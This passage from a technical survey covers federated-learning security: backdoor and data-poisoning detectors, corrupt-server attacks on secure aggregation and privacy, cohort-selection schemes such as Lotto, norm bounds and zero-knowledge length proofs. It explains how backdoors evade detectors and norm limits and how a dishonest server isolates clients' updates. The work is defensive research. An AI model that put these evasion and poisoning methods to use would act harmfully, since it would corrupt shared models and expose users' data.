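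It runs once, before training starts:

1. For each of its examples, a client calculates how that example alone would change a small part of the model's last layer. It converts the result into frequency components, where poisoned examples tend to separate from clean ones.
2. The client groups its examples by these components and sends the server the average of its largest group.
3. The server groups the averages from all clients and sends back the average of the largest group.
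4. The client adds this average to its own examples, groups them again, and trains only on the group that contains the server's average.

The procedure took about 13 seconds, around 1% of the training time. On clean data it reduced accuracy by less than 1 point, so false alarms did little harm.

The exchange with the server corrects clients whose own data are mostly poisoned and who would otherwise keep the wrong group of examples. In one test, 60% of the clients held 70% poisoned data, with half of those clients poisoned by one attacker and half by another. ProtegoFed found 99% of the poisoned examples with the server's correction and 11% without it. The correction worked because the 40% of clients with mostly clean data formed the largest single group, though not a majority. ProtegoFed fails when poisoned data dominate on every client.

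ProtegoFed also assumes that the clients and the server carry out its steps honestly, but a malicious client can skip them. When 40% of clients were malicious, the honest ones still found almost all the poison in their own data, but the finished model's backdoor worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed to filter the updates brought that back to zero. In another test, ProtegoFed found only 62% of poisoned examples designed to blend in with clean ones, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. This single test does not rule out disguised examples that would work better.

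### A detector for a malicious majority

In *FLAB*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a detector that still works when more than 80% of clients are compromised. It relies on malicious clients all relabelling many examples to the same target class, which is common in backdoor attacks on classifiers. Training on an excess of one class changes the output layer recognisably, because that layer has one adjustable constant, called a bias, for each class.

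For each update, the server measures how far the most extreme bias lies from the median of the others. It splits the clients into two groups by the size of this gap and treats the group with the larger gaps as suspects. It then finds the class that stands out most often among the suspects and removes every suspect update that points to that class.

The tests used 100 clients and cohorts of 20, and every compromised client took part in every round. A compromised share of 90% therefore means 18 of the 20 clients in the cohort, but only 18% of all clients. The table shows the backdoor's average success rate across rounds. MoNNA is another robust way of combining updates.

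| Task and compromised share of the cohort | Plain averaging | FLAME | FLTrust | MoNNA | FLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 81% | 15% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MNIST, 90% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 53% | 69% | 58% | 44% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 51% | 51% | 62% | 57% | 4% |

FLAB gave up some accuracy to do this. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 cohort compromised, its best accuracy was 63%, compared with 68% for plain averaging. It also removes a group of suspected clients in every round, even without an attack, so it can exclude honest clients that have many examples of one class. With no attack, its accuracy was 0.5 to 2 points lower than that of plain averaging.

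FLAB can work even when most clients are attackers because the server checks for one particular sign of an attack and doesn't need most clients to be normal. But it can miss attacks that don't show that sign. Wang and colleagues found that FLAB was ineffective against backdoors that left the number of examples in each class unchanged. Other detectors define normal behavior using a trusted dataset, an attack-free start or a client's past, and each is only as reliable as that source. PoisonedFL, for example, defeated both FLTrust and FLDetector.

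### A corrupt server

Sameera and colleagues explicitly assume that their server is honest, and the other detectors depend on the same assumption. A corrupt server can skip the check and claim to have run it. It can label honest clients as anomalies and exclude them until its own fake clients fill the cohort. It can also run a perfect detector and then insert a backdoor into the model, so a better detector does not stop this attacker.

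Moving detection to the clients only partly helps. ProtegoFed's clients examine their own data, but they use the server's average to decide which group of examples is clean. A corrupt server could send an average that leads them to keep the poisoned examples and discard good ones. The clients would need proof that the server calculated the average correctly, or a way to identify the clean group without that average.

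### Where detection remains useful

Only a corrupt server rules out server-run detection altogether. Secure aggregation rules out any detector that needs to read individual updates, including GShield and FLAB, but still allows searches of client data. A malicious majority defeats every detector that treats the most common behaviour as normal. Differences between honest clients cause false alarms and make attacks easier to hide, which weakens detection but doesn't make it useless.

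| Detector | What it needs access to | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, FreqFed | Every client's update | Fewer than half of the clients are affected |
| GShield | The last layer of every update | The first rounds contain no attackers |
| FLAB | The output-layer biases in every update | Attackers share a target class and change the class counts |
| ProtegoFed | Each client's own examples, and one average per client | Clients and server are honest, and the clients with mostly clean data form the largest group |

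Ten hospitals could reasonably use a detector if they trust their coordinator, accept that it will read every update, and plan for only one compromised member. They would still need protection against attacks designed to evade the detector. A phone keyboard that uses secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, cannot run the same detector. If the keyboard's operator may itself be compromised, a detector on the operator's server offers no protection.

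## Controlling who joins and who is picked

A defence can also act before any client sends an update. Admission controls limit the attacker's share of all clients, which mainly protects an honest server from malicious clients. Selection rules keep that share from growing among the clients picked for each round, which mainly protects clients from a dishonest server. Neither requires inspecting updates, so both work alongside secure aggregation.

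### Device checks

An operator can require remote attestation, in which a phone presents a signed statement about its hardware and software. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google did this on Android. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it checked that the device and the application were genuine instead of checking user accounts. The system in *Project Florida* (2023) also requires each device to present a certificate before joining a training task, and accepts verdicts from Google's Play Integrity service or Huawei's SysIntegrity.

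A working check shuts out emulators, so an attacker has to buy or hijack real devices. It also shuts out honest people whose phones fail the check, for instance because they run an unofficial version of Android.

Remote attestation cannot stop a genuine phone from training on bad data. Bonawitz and colleagues mention farms of unmodified phones whose operators try to steer a model, and leave that problem open. They claim only "some protection" against compromised devices. A genuine phone taken over by malware will still pass if the malware changes nothing that attestation measures.

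### Accounts, contracts and money

Verified accounts tie each client to a person, so an attacker needs a stolen, borrowed or forged identity for each fake client. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Hong Kong Post's digital certificates, which require a personal ID. But strict checks exclude people without identity documents and deter anyone who doesn't want their name linked to their typing. They also don't stop an attacker from using hijacked phones, because those phones already have their owners' verified accounts.

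Federations of organisations can rely on contracts. A hospital federation, for example, can vet each applicant, require security audits, and expel or sue a member that breaks the rules. An attacker would have to set up or impersonate a convincing hospital, which is much harder than creating an account. These requirements may exclude small clinics without lawyers or security staff. A contract also doesn't keep intruders out of a member's network, and it deters dishonest members only if the others can trace the damage to them, which secure aggregation makes harder.

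Fees are poorly suited to phones. Many users would decline to take part, and by the earlier cost formula, an attacker who wants to control 10% of all clients pays only a ninth of what the honest clients pay in total.

A refundable deposit costs honest clients less, but it deters an attacker only if the operator can prove misconduct before returning the money. An operator could keep the deposit of a client whose update fails a cryptographic check, but would return it to a client whose poisoned update passes.

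### Limits on how often a client takes part

Google's earlier system for training Gboard models let each client contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The limit was meant to protect privacy, because each further contribution by a client weakens its differential privacy guarantee. But it also restrains an attacker with few clients. If a round takes an hour, sending a malicious update in every round requires at least 144 clients instead of one.

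Limiting how often each client can take part does little against an attacker with many clients. The limit applies to everyone, so an attacker with 10% of the clients still makes about 10% of the contributions. The limit also slows training when there are few clients, and it is useless for ten hospitals that must all take part in every round. To enforce it, the server has to recognise returning clients, which conflicts with anonymity. If phones enforce the limit instead, altered software can ignore it.

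A dishonest server can get around the limit too. Some training methods correlate the noise they add between rounds so that they need less of it overall. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, describe a server that runs the same round twice, once with a target among fake clients and once with fake clients alone. Both results contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other leaves the target's update. To prevent this, they combine trusted hardware with a random group of clients who check the server's records each round. They put the chance of a forged record passing at a level such as 1 in 100 million.

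### A server that fills the cohort

An operator can bypass admission checks that it runs itself. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, note that Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's training for a research project. A dishonest server could do the same to spy on its users.

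In the attack that Boenisch and colleagues tested, the server selects one target and fills the rest of the cohort with fake clients that send zeros. Secure aggregation works as designed, but the sum it gives the server is the target's update. If each client is supposed to add a share of the noise, the fake ones add none, so in a cohort of 100 the noise on the target's update has only about a tenth of the intended standard deviation. The server also sends the target a model with altered parameters, which make the update reveal individual training examples.

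When the training data was small colour photographs, the server recovered noisy but often recognisable images. Different parts of the update contained copies of the same image, so averaging the copies removed some of the noise. The intended noise was only a tenth of the maximum length of an update, and heavier noise would have hidden more.

Other honest clients in the cohort help protect the target. In a test with a cohort of 50 clients and 20 photographs on the target's device, the server could isolate 87% of the photographs when all the other clients were fake (the paper's text gives 95%), 40% when ten clients were honest, counting the target, and none when 40 were honest. The server needs to cheat in only a few rounds, so the model still trains well and users have little reason to suspect an attack.

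The server can also break secure aggregation with far fewer colluding clients. An honest client will help rebuild either the target's pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both. A dishonest server can tell one group of honest clients that the target dropped out and another group that it did not. Each group releases its shares of a different mask, and the colluding clients release their shares of both.

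Let $s$ be the size of the cohort, $t$ the number of shares needed to rebuild a secret and $x$ the number of colluding clients. Each group must contain at least $t-x$ honest clients, so the attack works if $s-x \ge 2(t-x)$, which simplifies to

$$x \ge 2t-s .$$

For $s=100$ and $t=67$, the server needs 34 colluding clients. The other 66 split into two groups of 33, and each group's shares plus the colluders' 34 make 67. With 33 colluders, the smaller group would leave the server one share short. With $t=80$, the server needs 60 colluders, but the round fails if more than 20 clients drop out, compared with 33 for $t=67$.

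Colluders below this threshold can still weaken differential privacy by leaving out the noise they are supposed to add. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 clients training on handwritten characters for 50 rounds, with 70 clients in each cohort. When 40% of participants were dishonest, the privacy budget rose from the planned $\varepsilon = 6$ to 11.8. One client's presence can change the odds of a result by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$, so this limit rose from about 400 to about 130,000.

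A server may not need colluding clients to isolate one client's update. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, had the server select a target with five other clients, then select the same five without the target. If the model has barely changed between the two rounds, subtracting the second sum of updates from the first gives a result close to the target's update. They used this result to guess whether particular images were in the target's training data, and were right 74% of the time on average, against 50% for random guessing. Admission controls cannot prevent this attack, because every client involved is genuine and honest.

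### How Lotto takes the choice away from the server

Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to keep the share of dishonest clients in each cohort close to their share of the population. Suppose there are 100,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest, and the cohort has 200 places. A server that can choose the cohort freely can group one target with 199 dishonest clients, whereas a random draw would select two on average.

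Lotto runs the draw on the clients' devices, using a verifiable random function. This function turns a secret key and a public input into a number that looks random and a proof that the number is correct, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Each pair of key and input produces only one valid number, so a client can't keep drawing until it wins.

1. Each client registers with a key registry that is independent of the server. The registry generates the client's keys for the draw, publishes the public key and sends the client the secret one in encrypted form.
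2. The server announces the round number and the size of the population. Each client applies its function to the round number and volunteers if the result falls in the lowest 0.26% of the range. About 260 clients volunteer, 30% more than the round needs, because the number varies and the round cannot go ahead with fewer than 200.
3. The server is supposed to pick 200 of the volunteers at random. It sends each of them the full list, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
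4. Each member checks that the list has 200 entries and includes itself, that every number qualifies and that every proof matches a key in the registry. It also checks that the server has not used this round number before.
5. Each member signs its list, and the server passes the signatures on. A member leaves if a signature is missing or belongs to a different list, so the server cannot show different lists to different clients. Secure aggregation then uses the keys of the clients on this list.

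The server can still cheat in step 3 by discarding only honest volunteers. With a 30% surplus, this raises the expected share of dishonest clients by a factor of at most about 1.3. The server could also lie about the population size in step 2. If it announced 1,000 clients instead of 100,000, the cut-off would rise to 26%, and about 260 of the 1,000 dishonest clients would qualify, enough to fill the cohort. Clients therefore refuse to take part if the announced population is below a minimum fixed in advance.

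Jiang and colleagues also considered a simpler version in which the server runs the draw using the clients' public keys. Clients can check the result just as well, but the server can work out in advance which rounds each client will qualify for. It can then find the client that qualifies most often and keep it in the cohort every time it qualifies. In one example, this raised the privacy loss from $\varepsilon = 1.8$ to 2.3.

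### The chance of a bad cohort

With a fair draw of 200 from 100,000 clients, the chance of ten or more dishonest clients is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{200}\frac{\binom{1000}{k}\binom{99000}{200-k}}{\binom{100000}{200}} \approx 0.000039 ,$$

or about one round in 26,000. For Lotto, assume that the server keeps every dishonest volunteer. Each dishonest client volunteers with probability $p = 0.0026$, so by Jiang and colleagues' bound the chance is at most

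$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{9}\binom{1000}{i}p^i(1-p)^{1000-i} \approx 0.00037 ,$$

or about one round in 2,700. Over 1,000 rounds, it could happen at least once with a probability of up to 31%. But ten dishonest clients do little harm to secure aggregation. If rebuilding a secret takes 134 of the 200 shares, the server needs 68 colluders.

| How the cohort is chosen | Dishonest clients on average | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 68 or more |
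|---|---|---|---|
| Server chooses freely | As many as it wants | Certain if it wants them | Certain if it wants them |
| Fair random draw | 2 | 1 in 26,000 | Below $10^{-76}$ |
| Lotto with a dishonest server | Up to 2.6 | Up to 1 in 2,700 | Below $10^{-69}$ |

Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect on privacy for the same cohort size and 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them dishonest. The training run's privacy loss was $\varepsilon = 1.8$ with Lotto, compared with 265 when the server could choose clients freely, which is no meaningful guarantee.

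### Preferring better clients

Many operators don't want a purely random cohort, because fast phones with useful data train a model sooner. The server cannot prove to clients that it has ranked them honestly, so Lotto only allows it to remove some of the worst clients from the pool before the random draw.

A dishonest server could raise the share of dishonest clients by removing only honest ones. If 5% of the population is dishonest and the server removes 75% of all clients, that share can rise to 20%. The minimum population size limits how many the server can remove. In tests with 700 clients, Jiang and colleagues removed those in the bottom 20% for either speed or data quality. Training reached its target about as fast as with Oort, a leading method that picks the best clients directly, and 1.6 to 3 times as fast as with random selection.

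### What the checks cost

Jiang and colleagues report that Lotto lengthened rounds by less than 10%. Their figures for the largest handwriting test show a slightly larger increase, from 3.46 minutes per round with ordinary random selection to 3.82 with Lotto. Participants' own time rose by up to 40%, though much of this ran in parallel and did not delay the round. Network traffic grew by less than 1%.

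These tests had at most 70 clients in a cohort. Every member receives the whole list, so total list traffic grows with the square of the cohort's size. A cohort of 5,000 would receive 25 million list entries in total per round.

Nguyen and colleagues use a public blockchain instead of having members check the full list. The random input comes from recent blocks, and the server commits to its list of selected clients on the chain. Unlike in Lotto, a client that qualified but is missing from the list can file a dispute and force the server to include it. With a million clients and 10,000 selected per round, the server took 5.8 seconds to check the proofs and each client needed 0.03 seconds of computation. The scheme relies on honest miners controlling most of the blockchain's computing power.

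### Who keeps the registry honest

A fair draw selects dishonest clients in about the same proportion as they appear in the registry. If the server can register a million fake clients alongside 100,000 real ones, about 91% of a fairly drawn cohort will be fake, even though all of Lotto's checks would pass.

Jiang and colleagues argue that registering millions of identities would be too expensive, since key registries usually require a unique, verifiable identifier for each. That holds only if the registry enforces the requirement against the server's operator. Boenisch and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can register its fake clients before training starts. Gilbert (2022) adds in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that an outside company running the registry might collude with the server or take a bribe, or that the server might impersonate it. Takagi and Hasegawa's system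 also needs a trusted registry, to certify that malicious clients do not exceed a given share of the list. Nguyen and colleagues use a blockchain to make the draw fair, but clients register with the server itself, so the blockchain does not show that the listed clients are real.

In Lotto, a corrupt registry can also rig the draw without adding any clients. It generates the keys, so it can keep generating new ones for a dishonest client until one wins in a chosen round. In the example, each key wins with probability 0.0026, so this takes about 385 attempts per client. Preparing 199 dishonest clients for the same round would take about 77,000 attempts, which is easy for a computer.

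A network of phones therefore needs a registry run by someone other than the server's operator, with identity checks that outsiders can audit. A group of ten hospitals can avoid the problem by exchanging keys in person and including every hospital in every round.

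## Limiting what each client can contribute

Even a fair draw from an honest registry lets some malicious clients into the cohort. A norm bound limits what each of them can contribute by capping the length of its update at a maximum $T$, like the cap of 2 in the first five-client example. The length, or norm, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an update that changes two parameters by 3 and 4 has length 5.

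Shrinking longer updates to length $T$ is called clipping. In the form that Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested on backdoors, the server replaces each update $\Delta_k$ with

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta_k\|/T\right)} .$$

With $T=2$, the server divides the update of length 5 by 2.5, so the changes of 3 and 4 become 1.2 and 1.6. Updates of length 2 or less stay as they are. The server could instead reject updates longer than $T$. This is equivalent against an attacker who knows $T$, because that attacker never sends a longer update, but honest clients whose updates are too long would lose their whole contribution.

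### How far malicious clients can move the average

Suppose that $n$ clients have equal weight and that a set $M$ of $m$ clients is malicious. Their part of the average is the sum of their clipped updates divided by $n$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in M}\bar\Delta_k\right\| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\in M}\|\bar\Delta_k\| \le \frac{mT}{n} .$$

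The malicious clients reach this limit by all sending the same update of length $T$. The limit applies to how far they shift the average from what it would be if they had sent zeros. The shift can be up to twice as large when measured from the average that would result if they had sent honest updates.

With $n = 1{,}000$ and $T = 1$, 1% malicious clients can shift the average by at most 0.01 per round, and 40% can shift it by at most 0.4. If they push in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, as PoisonedFL does, the shifts can add up to 10 and 400, not counting the opposing effect of honest clients' updates. Reducing $T$ to 0.1 only makes the attacker take ten times as many rounds to go as far.

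Malicious clients gain influence by coordinating. In the same example, if the 600 honest clients sent updates of length 1 in unrelated directions, their part of the average would have a length of about $\sqrt{600}/1000 \approx 0.024$, compared with 0.4 for the 400 malicious clients, whose updates all point in the same direction. Real honest updates partly agree, so the length of their part is between 0.024 and 0.6.

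### Equal weights and dataset limits

The limit of $mT/n$ holds only if every client has the same weight, but federated averaging weights clients by the number of examples they report, which the server cannot check. Suppose 999 honest clients have 100 examples each and one malicious client claims 99,900. The malicious client gets half the total weight, so it can shift the average by $0.5T$ instead of $0.001T$.

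*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that one malicious client can replace the whole model under Multi-Metrics, a detector that weights the updates it accepts by reported dataset size. The client must pass the detector and claim enough data.

Giving every client equal weight solves the problem, but a phone with ten examples then counts as much as one with ten thousand. As a compromise, the server can cap how many examples count towards a client's weight. With a cap of 200 in the example above, the malicious client could shift the average by about $0.002T$, twice as far as with equal weights. This cap affects only the weights, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues limit the data each client trains on.

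### Choosing the limit

Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. In every round, one attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model read 7s by certain writers as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. Limiting each update's norm to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, while a limit of 5 was too loose.

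These numbers do not carry over to other models. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on other tasks. With a limit of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still worked 60–70% of the time. With a limit of 15, a backdoor in a tweet sentiment classifier worked 43% of the time.

A fixed limit also becomes looser during training, because honest updates get shorter as the model improves. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets the limit each round at 1.5 times the median length of the updates. Using the median itself would have affected half of all updates. The 1.5 multiple gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 for handwritten digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for CIFAR-10 photographs. These limits stopped backdoors on common kinds of image without slowing training.

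With secure aggregation, clients have to report the lengths of their own updates, and malicious ones can lie. If 40% of clients report enormous lengths, the median of all reports is the 83rd percentile of the honest ones. The server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median, so the limit rises but can't exceed 1.5 times the largest honest length. If more than half of clients lie, they can set the limit as high as they like.

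RoFL also offers a way to set the limit without comparing clients with one another. The server computes an update on public data and bases the limit on that update's length. Malicious clients cannot influence that calculation directly, but the limit will be wrong if the public data are much easier or harder to learn than the clients' own.

### What a tight limit costs

If the limit is too low, honest clients shorten their updates so much that training slows down. Lycklama and colleagues saw this at a limit of 0.1 for digits and 1.0 for photographs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reported in 2018 that clipping and noise strong enough to stop its backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

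A limit on update length is likely to affect clients with rare data the most. Once the model handles common inputs well, clients with ordinary data have little left to correct and send short updates. A client whose user writes in a minority dialect may still need a large correction. If its update has length 4 and the limit is 1, scaling the update down to the limit removes three-quarters of the correction. A client that takes part repeatedly, such as a hospital, can make up the difference in later rounds, but a phone that takes part only once cannot.

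Clipping still harms unusual clients less than removing them does. In one experiment in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), ten honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the standard dataset lacks. Krum never selected an update from any of them. A norm bound would have used all ten updates, scaling down any that exceeded it.

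### Backdoors that fit inside the limit

*Attack of the Tails* is mainly about edge-case backdoors, which make the model misclassify inputs that are ordinary to a person but almost absent from the training data. Examples included Southwest planes labelled as trucks and favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative. Few honest clients have such examples, so few honest updates correct the mistake, and the attacker doesn't need a large update to outweigh them.

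In these tests, malicious clients making up only 0.5–1% of the total could get past every defence, including the norm bound, by keeping their updates within the permitted length. They could get past the norm bound even by changing only their training data. The backdoors became weaker when honest clients held correctly labelled copies of the same rare examples, but remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of them.

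Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a backdoor can be small. Researchers have long known that tiny changes to an input can make a neural network misclassify it. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ are enough for each of $q$ target inputs. An attacker can then get the same mistakes on the unmodified inputs by changing one layer of the model, without affecting the other examples considered. The change to the layer need be no longer than

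$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{q}}{\rho} ,$$

where $\rho$ is larger the more distinct the examples look to that layer. If tiny input changes can fool the model, a small model change can therefore hold a backdoor. The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are examples, so it does not directly cover most real networks.

Lycklama and colleagues measured how long such attacks take with one malicious client in every round and the limit set at 1.5 times the median. Backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, never worked more than 10% of the time. A backdoor on European-style 7s worked 50% of the time after 75 rounds, and one on Southwest planes reached the same rate after 500. Neither succeeded when the attacker had only one round.

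An attacker can create rare inputs instead of finding naturally rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to common images, and the combination was rare enough for the attack to work. Attack success rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photographs.

They still recommend norm bounds for large systems, where an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to take part in round after round. But in a federation of ten hospitals, a single compromised member takes part in every round.

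In a recent test of that situation, Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker one client out of 20 and full knowledge of both the honest updates and the exact limit. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 90% of the time with a norm bound and nearly 100% without any defence. Every limit loose enough for useful training let this attacker succeed. When the server also retrained the model on 2,000 clean images, the attacker needed four of the 20 clients to raise the backdoor's success rate above 50%, and with four it reached 68%.

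These results conflict less than they seem to, because the attackers differed. Sun and colleagues' attacker controlled one client in 30 and targeted 7s that honest clients could also hold with correct labels. Fenaux and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case, in which the attacker controlled a larger share of clients and could see everyone's updates. Designers can't rely on a norm bound to stop a persistent attacker when no honest client has data that contradict the backdoor.

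### When bounded updates are little better than poisoned data

A norm bound removes much of the benefit of forging updates. Lycklama and colleagues compared attackers who could send any update within the bound with attackers who ran the genuine training software on poisoned data, and concluded that forging does "little better." In their tests on common inputs, poisoned data achieved at least 60% of the backdoor success of forged updates. Forging could therefore be up to two-thirds more effective, which is more than "little better" suggests. But without a bound, a single forged update could install the backdoor in one round.

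The number of malicious clients therefore matters more. In the digit experiments, the backdoor almost never worked when two of the 30 clients in each cohort were malicious, but it worked more than half the time when eight were. On photographs, its success rate was low with two malicious clients out of 40 and above 50% with 20.

Many malicious clients can therefore succeed by following the protocol exactly and training on bad data. Their updates are valid, so stricter length checks will not expose them. In the instruction-tuning experiments described earlier, honest clients with poisoned examples posed the same danger. The norm bound still helps because the attacker has to control many clients instead of one, which makes admission checks more effective.

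### Proving the length of a hidden update

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server cannot clip them, and a malicious client cannot be trusted to clip its own. RoFL therefore requires each client to send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the client's update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it.

1. **Commit to the update.** The client publishes a commitment to each entry, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the value and prevents the client from changing it later. To commit to a value $x$, the client picks a random $r$ and computes $C = g^x h^r$. Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to $x$ and $r$.
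2. **Prove that the length is within the limit.** The client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that each square is correct. It then gives a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies within a given range, for the sum of the squares. The sum must not exceed $T^2$. One way to build a range proof is to split the number into binary digits and prove that each digit is 0 or 1. With three digits, for example, the number cannot exceed 7.
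3. **Prove that the committed value is the one in the sum.** Otherwise a client could prove something about a harmless update and submit a different one. RoFL prevents this by using the commitment itself as the masked message, with $r$ as the mask.

The third step works because multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them:

$$g^{x_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{x_2}h^{r_2} = g^{x_1+x_2}h^{r_1+r_2} .$$

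The server multiplies all the clients' commitments and removes the combined mask, which it learns through secure aggregation. This leaves $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. The server can then compute each entry of the sum because the entries are small. Each client also sends $g^r$, which lets the server check that the masks add up to the combined mask.

The second step can fail because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. Suppose numbers wrap at 100, as in the earlier secure aggregation example, and the length limit is 5, so the squares may add up to at most 25. An update whose only non-zero entry is 10 is twice the allowed length, but its square, 100, wraps around to 0 and passes the check. RoFL therefore also requires a range proof for every entry. If no entry can exceed 5, the squares in a two-entry update add up to at most 50 and cannot wrap. A real system wraps at a far larger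 number, which allows for many more entries.

### What RoFL costs

The proofs take much longer than ordinary secure aggregation. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. The server needed about 20 seconds per client. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update.

Both computation and upload grow in proportion to the number of parameters. At the same rate, a billion parameters would take the faster machine about a week and require an upload of nearly 300 GB for each round. Lycklama and colleagues reduced both by training a compressed version of the model with fewer parameters. For a photograph classifier with 273,000 parameters, this shortened a round from an estimated 2,250 seconds to 208, compared with 21 for secure aggregation alone. Accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

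They used a different method to reduce the computation for a simpler rule, which limits each entry separately instead of the total length. After the clients have committed, the server picks random entries and requests range proofs only for those. If 0.5% of a client's entries break the rule, the probability that checking $c$ entries misses all of them is about $0.995^c$. About 3,700 checks reduce this to 1 in 100 million, however large the model is. The client's time for 262,000 parameters fell from 154 seconds to 9 seconds.

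But a client that breaks the rule in only one of 262,000 entries would escape detection about 98.6% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues considered such an attack very difficult but could not rule it out. They did not use this shortcut for total length, because one huge entry can make the sum of squares wrap around.

### EIFFeL and RiseFL

In RoFL, the server verifies the proofs, while *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients verify one another's. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and gives one share to every other client. No small group can read the update, but the clients can jointly check the proof and help the server add up the valid updates. The proof can cover almost any public rule, not only a length limit. The server drops invalid updates and continues, so a malicious client cannot stop training by submitting one.

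Some verifiers may return false shares or disappear. EIFFeL handles both with an error-correcting code, the kind of mathematics that makes a scratched disc readable. If $m$ clients are malicious and all return false shares, recovery from $n$ shares works as long as the number of dropouts $e$ satisfies

$$3m + e < n .$$

With 100 shares and ten malicious clients, up to 69 shares may go missing. With 30 malicious clients, the limit is nine.

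Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported that EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round for a digit classifier with 100 clients. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested it in a different set-up in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and found that it needed more than 150 seconds per client for 10,000 parameters, compared with 7.6 seconds for local training.

Zhu and colleagues' own system, RiseFL, estimates the length instead of checking every entry. After each client has committed to its update $u$, everyone generates the same $k$ random vectors $a_1,\dots,a_k$. For each one, the client multiplies its entries by the matching entries of $u$ and adds up the results, which gives a single number, $\langle a_i,u\rangle$. The square of this number equals $\|u\|^2$ on average. The client then proves that

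$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\langle a_i,u\rangle^2 \le T^2\gamma ,$$

without revealing the individual numbers. Since the sum is random, $\gamma$ has to be somewhat larger than $k$, or honest clients close to the limit would sometimes fail. Zhu and colleagues choose it so that an honest client fails with a probability of at most $2^{-128}$.

The drawback is some slack in the limit. With $k=3{,}000$, $\gamma$ is about 4,130. An update 17% longer than $T$ passes about half the time, while one 30% longer passes less than once in a trillion attempts. A designer calculating $mT/n$ should therefore replace $T$ with a value about 30% larger.

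A dishonest server could learn about particular parameters if it chose the vectors itself. RiseFL prevents this by deriving the vectors from a scrambled combination of the server's random number and all the clients' public keys. Zhu and colleagues report that clients needed up to 53 times less computation with RiseFL than with RoFL, and up to 164 times less than with EIFFeL.

| | RoFL | EIFFeL | RiseFL |
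|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be malicious without exposing updates | The server and a limited share of clients | The server and up to $m$ clients | The server and fewer than half of the clients |
| Who must be honest for the length check to work | The server | The server and more than two-thirds of the clients | The server and more than half of the clients |
| Client computation | 157–514 seconds for 262,000 parameters | More than 150 seconds for 10,000 parameters | Up to 53 times less than RoFL |
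| What each client uploads | 75 MB for 262,000 parameters | A share of the whole update for every other client | One commitment per parameter, plus proofs about the $k$ random vectors |
| Dropouts | As many as the underlying secure aggregation allows | Fewer than $n-3m$ | At least $m+1$ clients must return valid shares at the end |
| Response to cheating | Drops updates with invalid proofs, but restarts the round if masks do not add up | Drops the invalid update | Drops the invalid update |

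### Newer systems and the number of exchanges

In a talk on *ACORN*, Li explained that clients prove that they encoded their updates correctly and that the updates meet the server's conditions. The paper of the same name (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 seconds of client computation for updates with 250,000 entries.

A version called ACORN-robust can finish a round despite invalid updates, but the number of exchanges between server and clients grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. This matters for phones, which may lose their connection at any exchange. *Armadillo* offers similar protection with a fixed number of exchanges, and the server always gets the sum of the valid updates. It requires a similar amount of computation to ACORN-robust.

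*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) uses functional encryption, in which a decryption key reveals only the result of a chosen calculation. It works with one server and no trusted third party. But the server must follow the protocol and already hold a clean dataset, so VFEFL requires more trust in the server than RoFL, EIFFeL or RiseFL does.

### The server still decides what to accept

Zero-knowledge proofs about updates protect an honest server from dishonest clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the server has no reason to accept invalid updates, because it wants a good model. That is reasonable for an operator acting in its own interest, but an attacker who has taken over the server can skip these checks, like any others the server runs.

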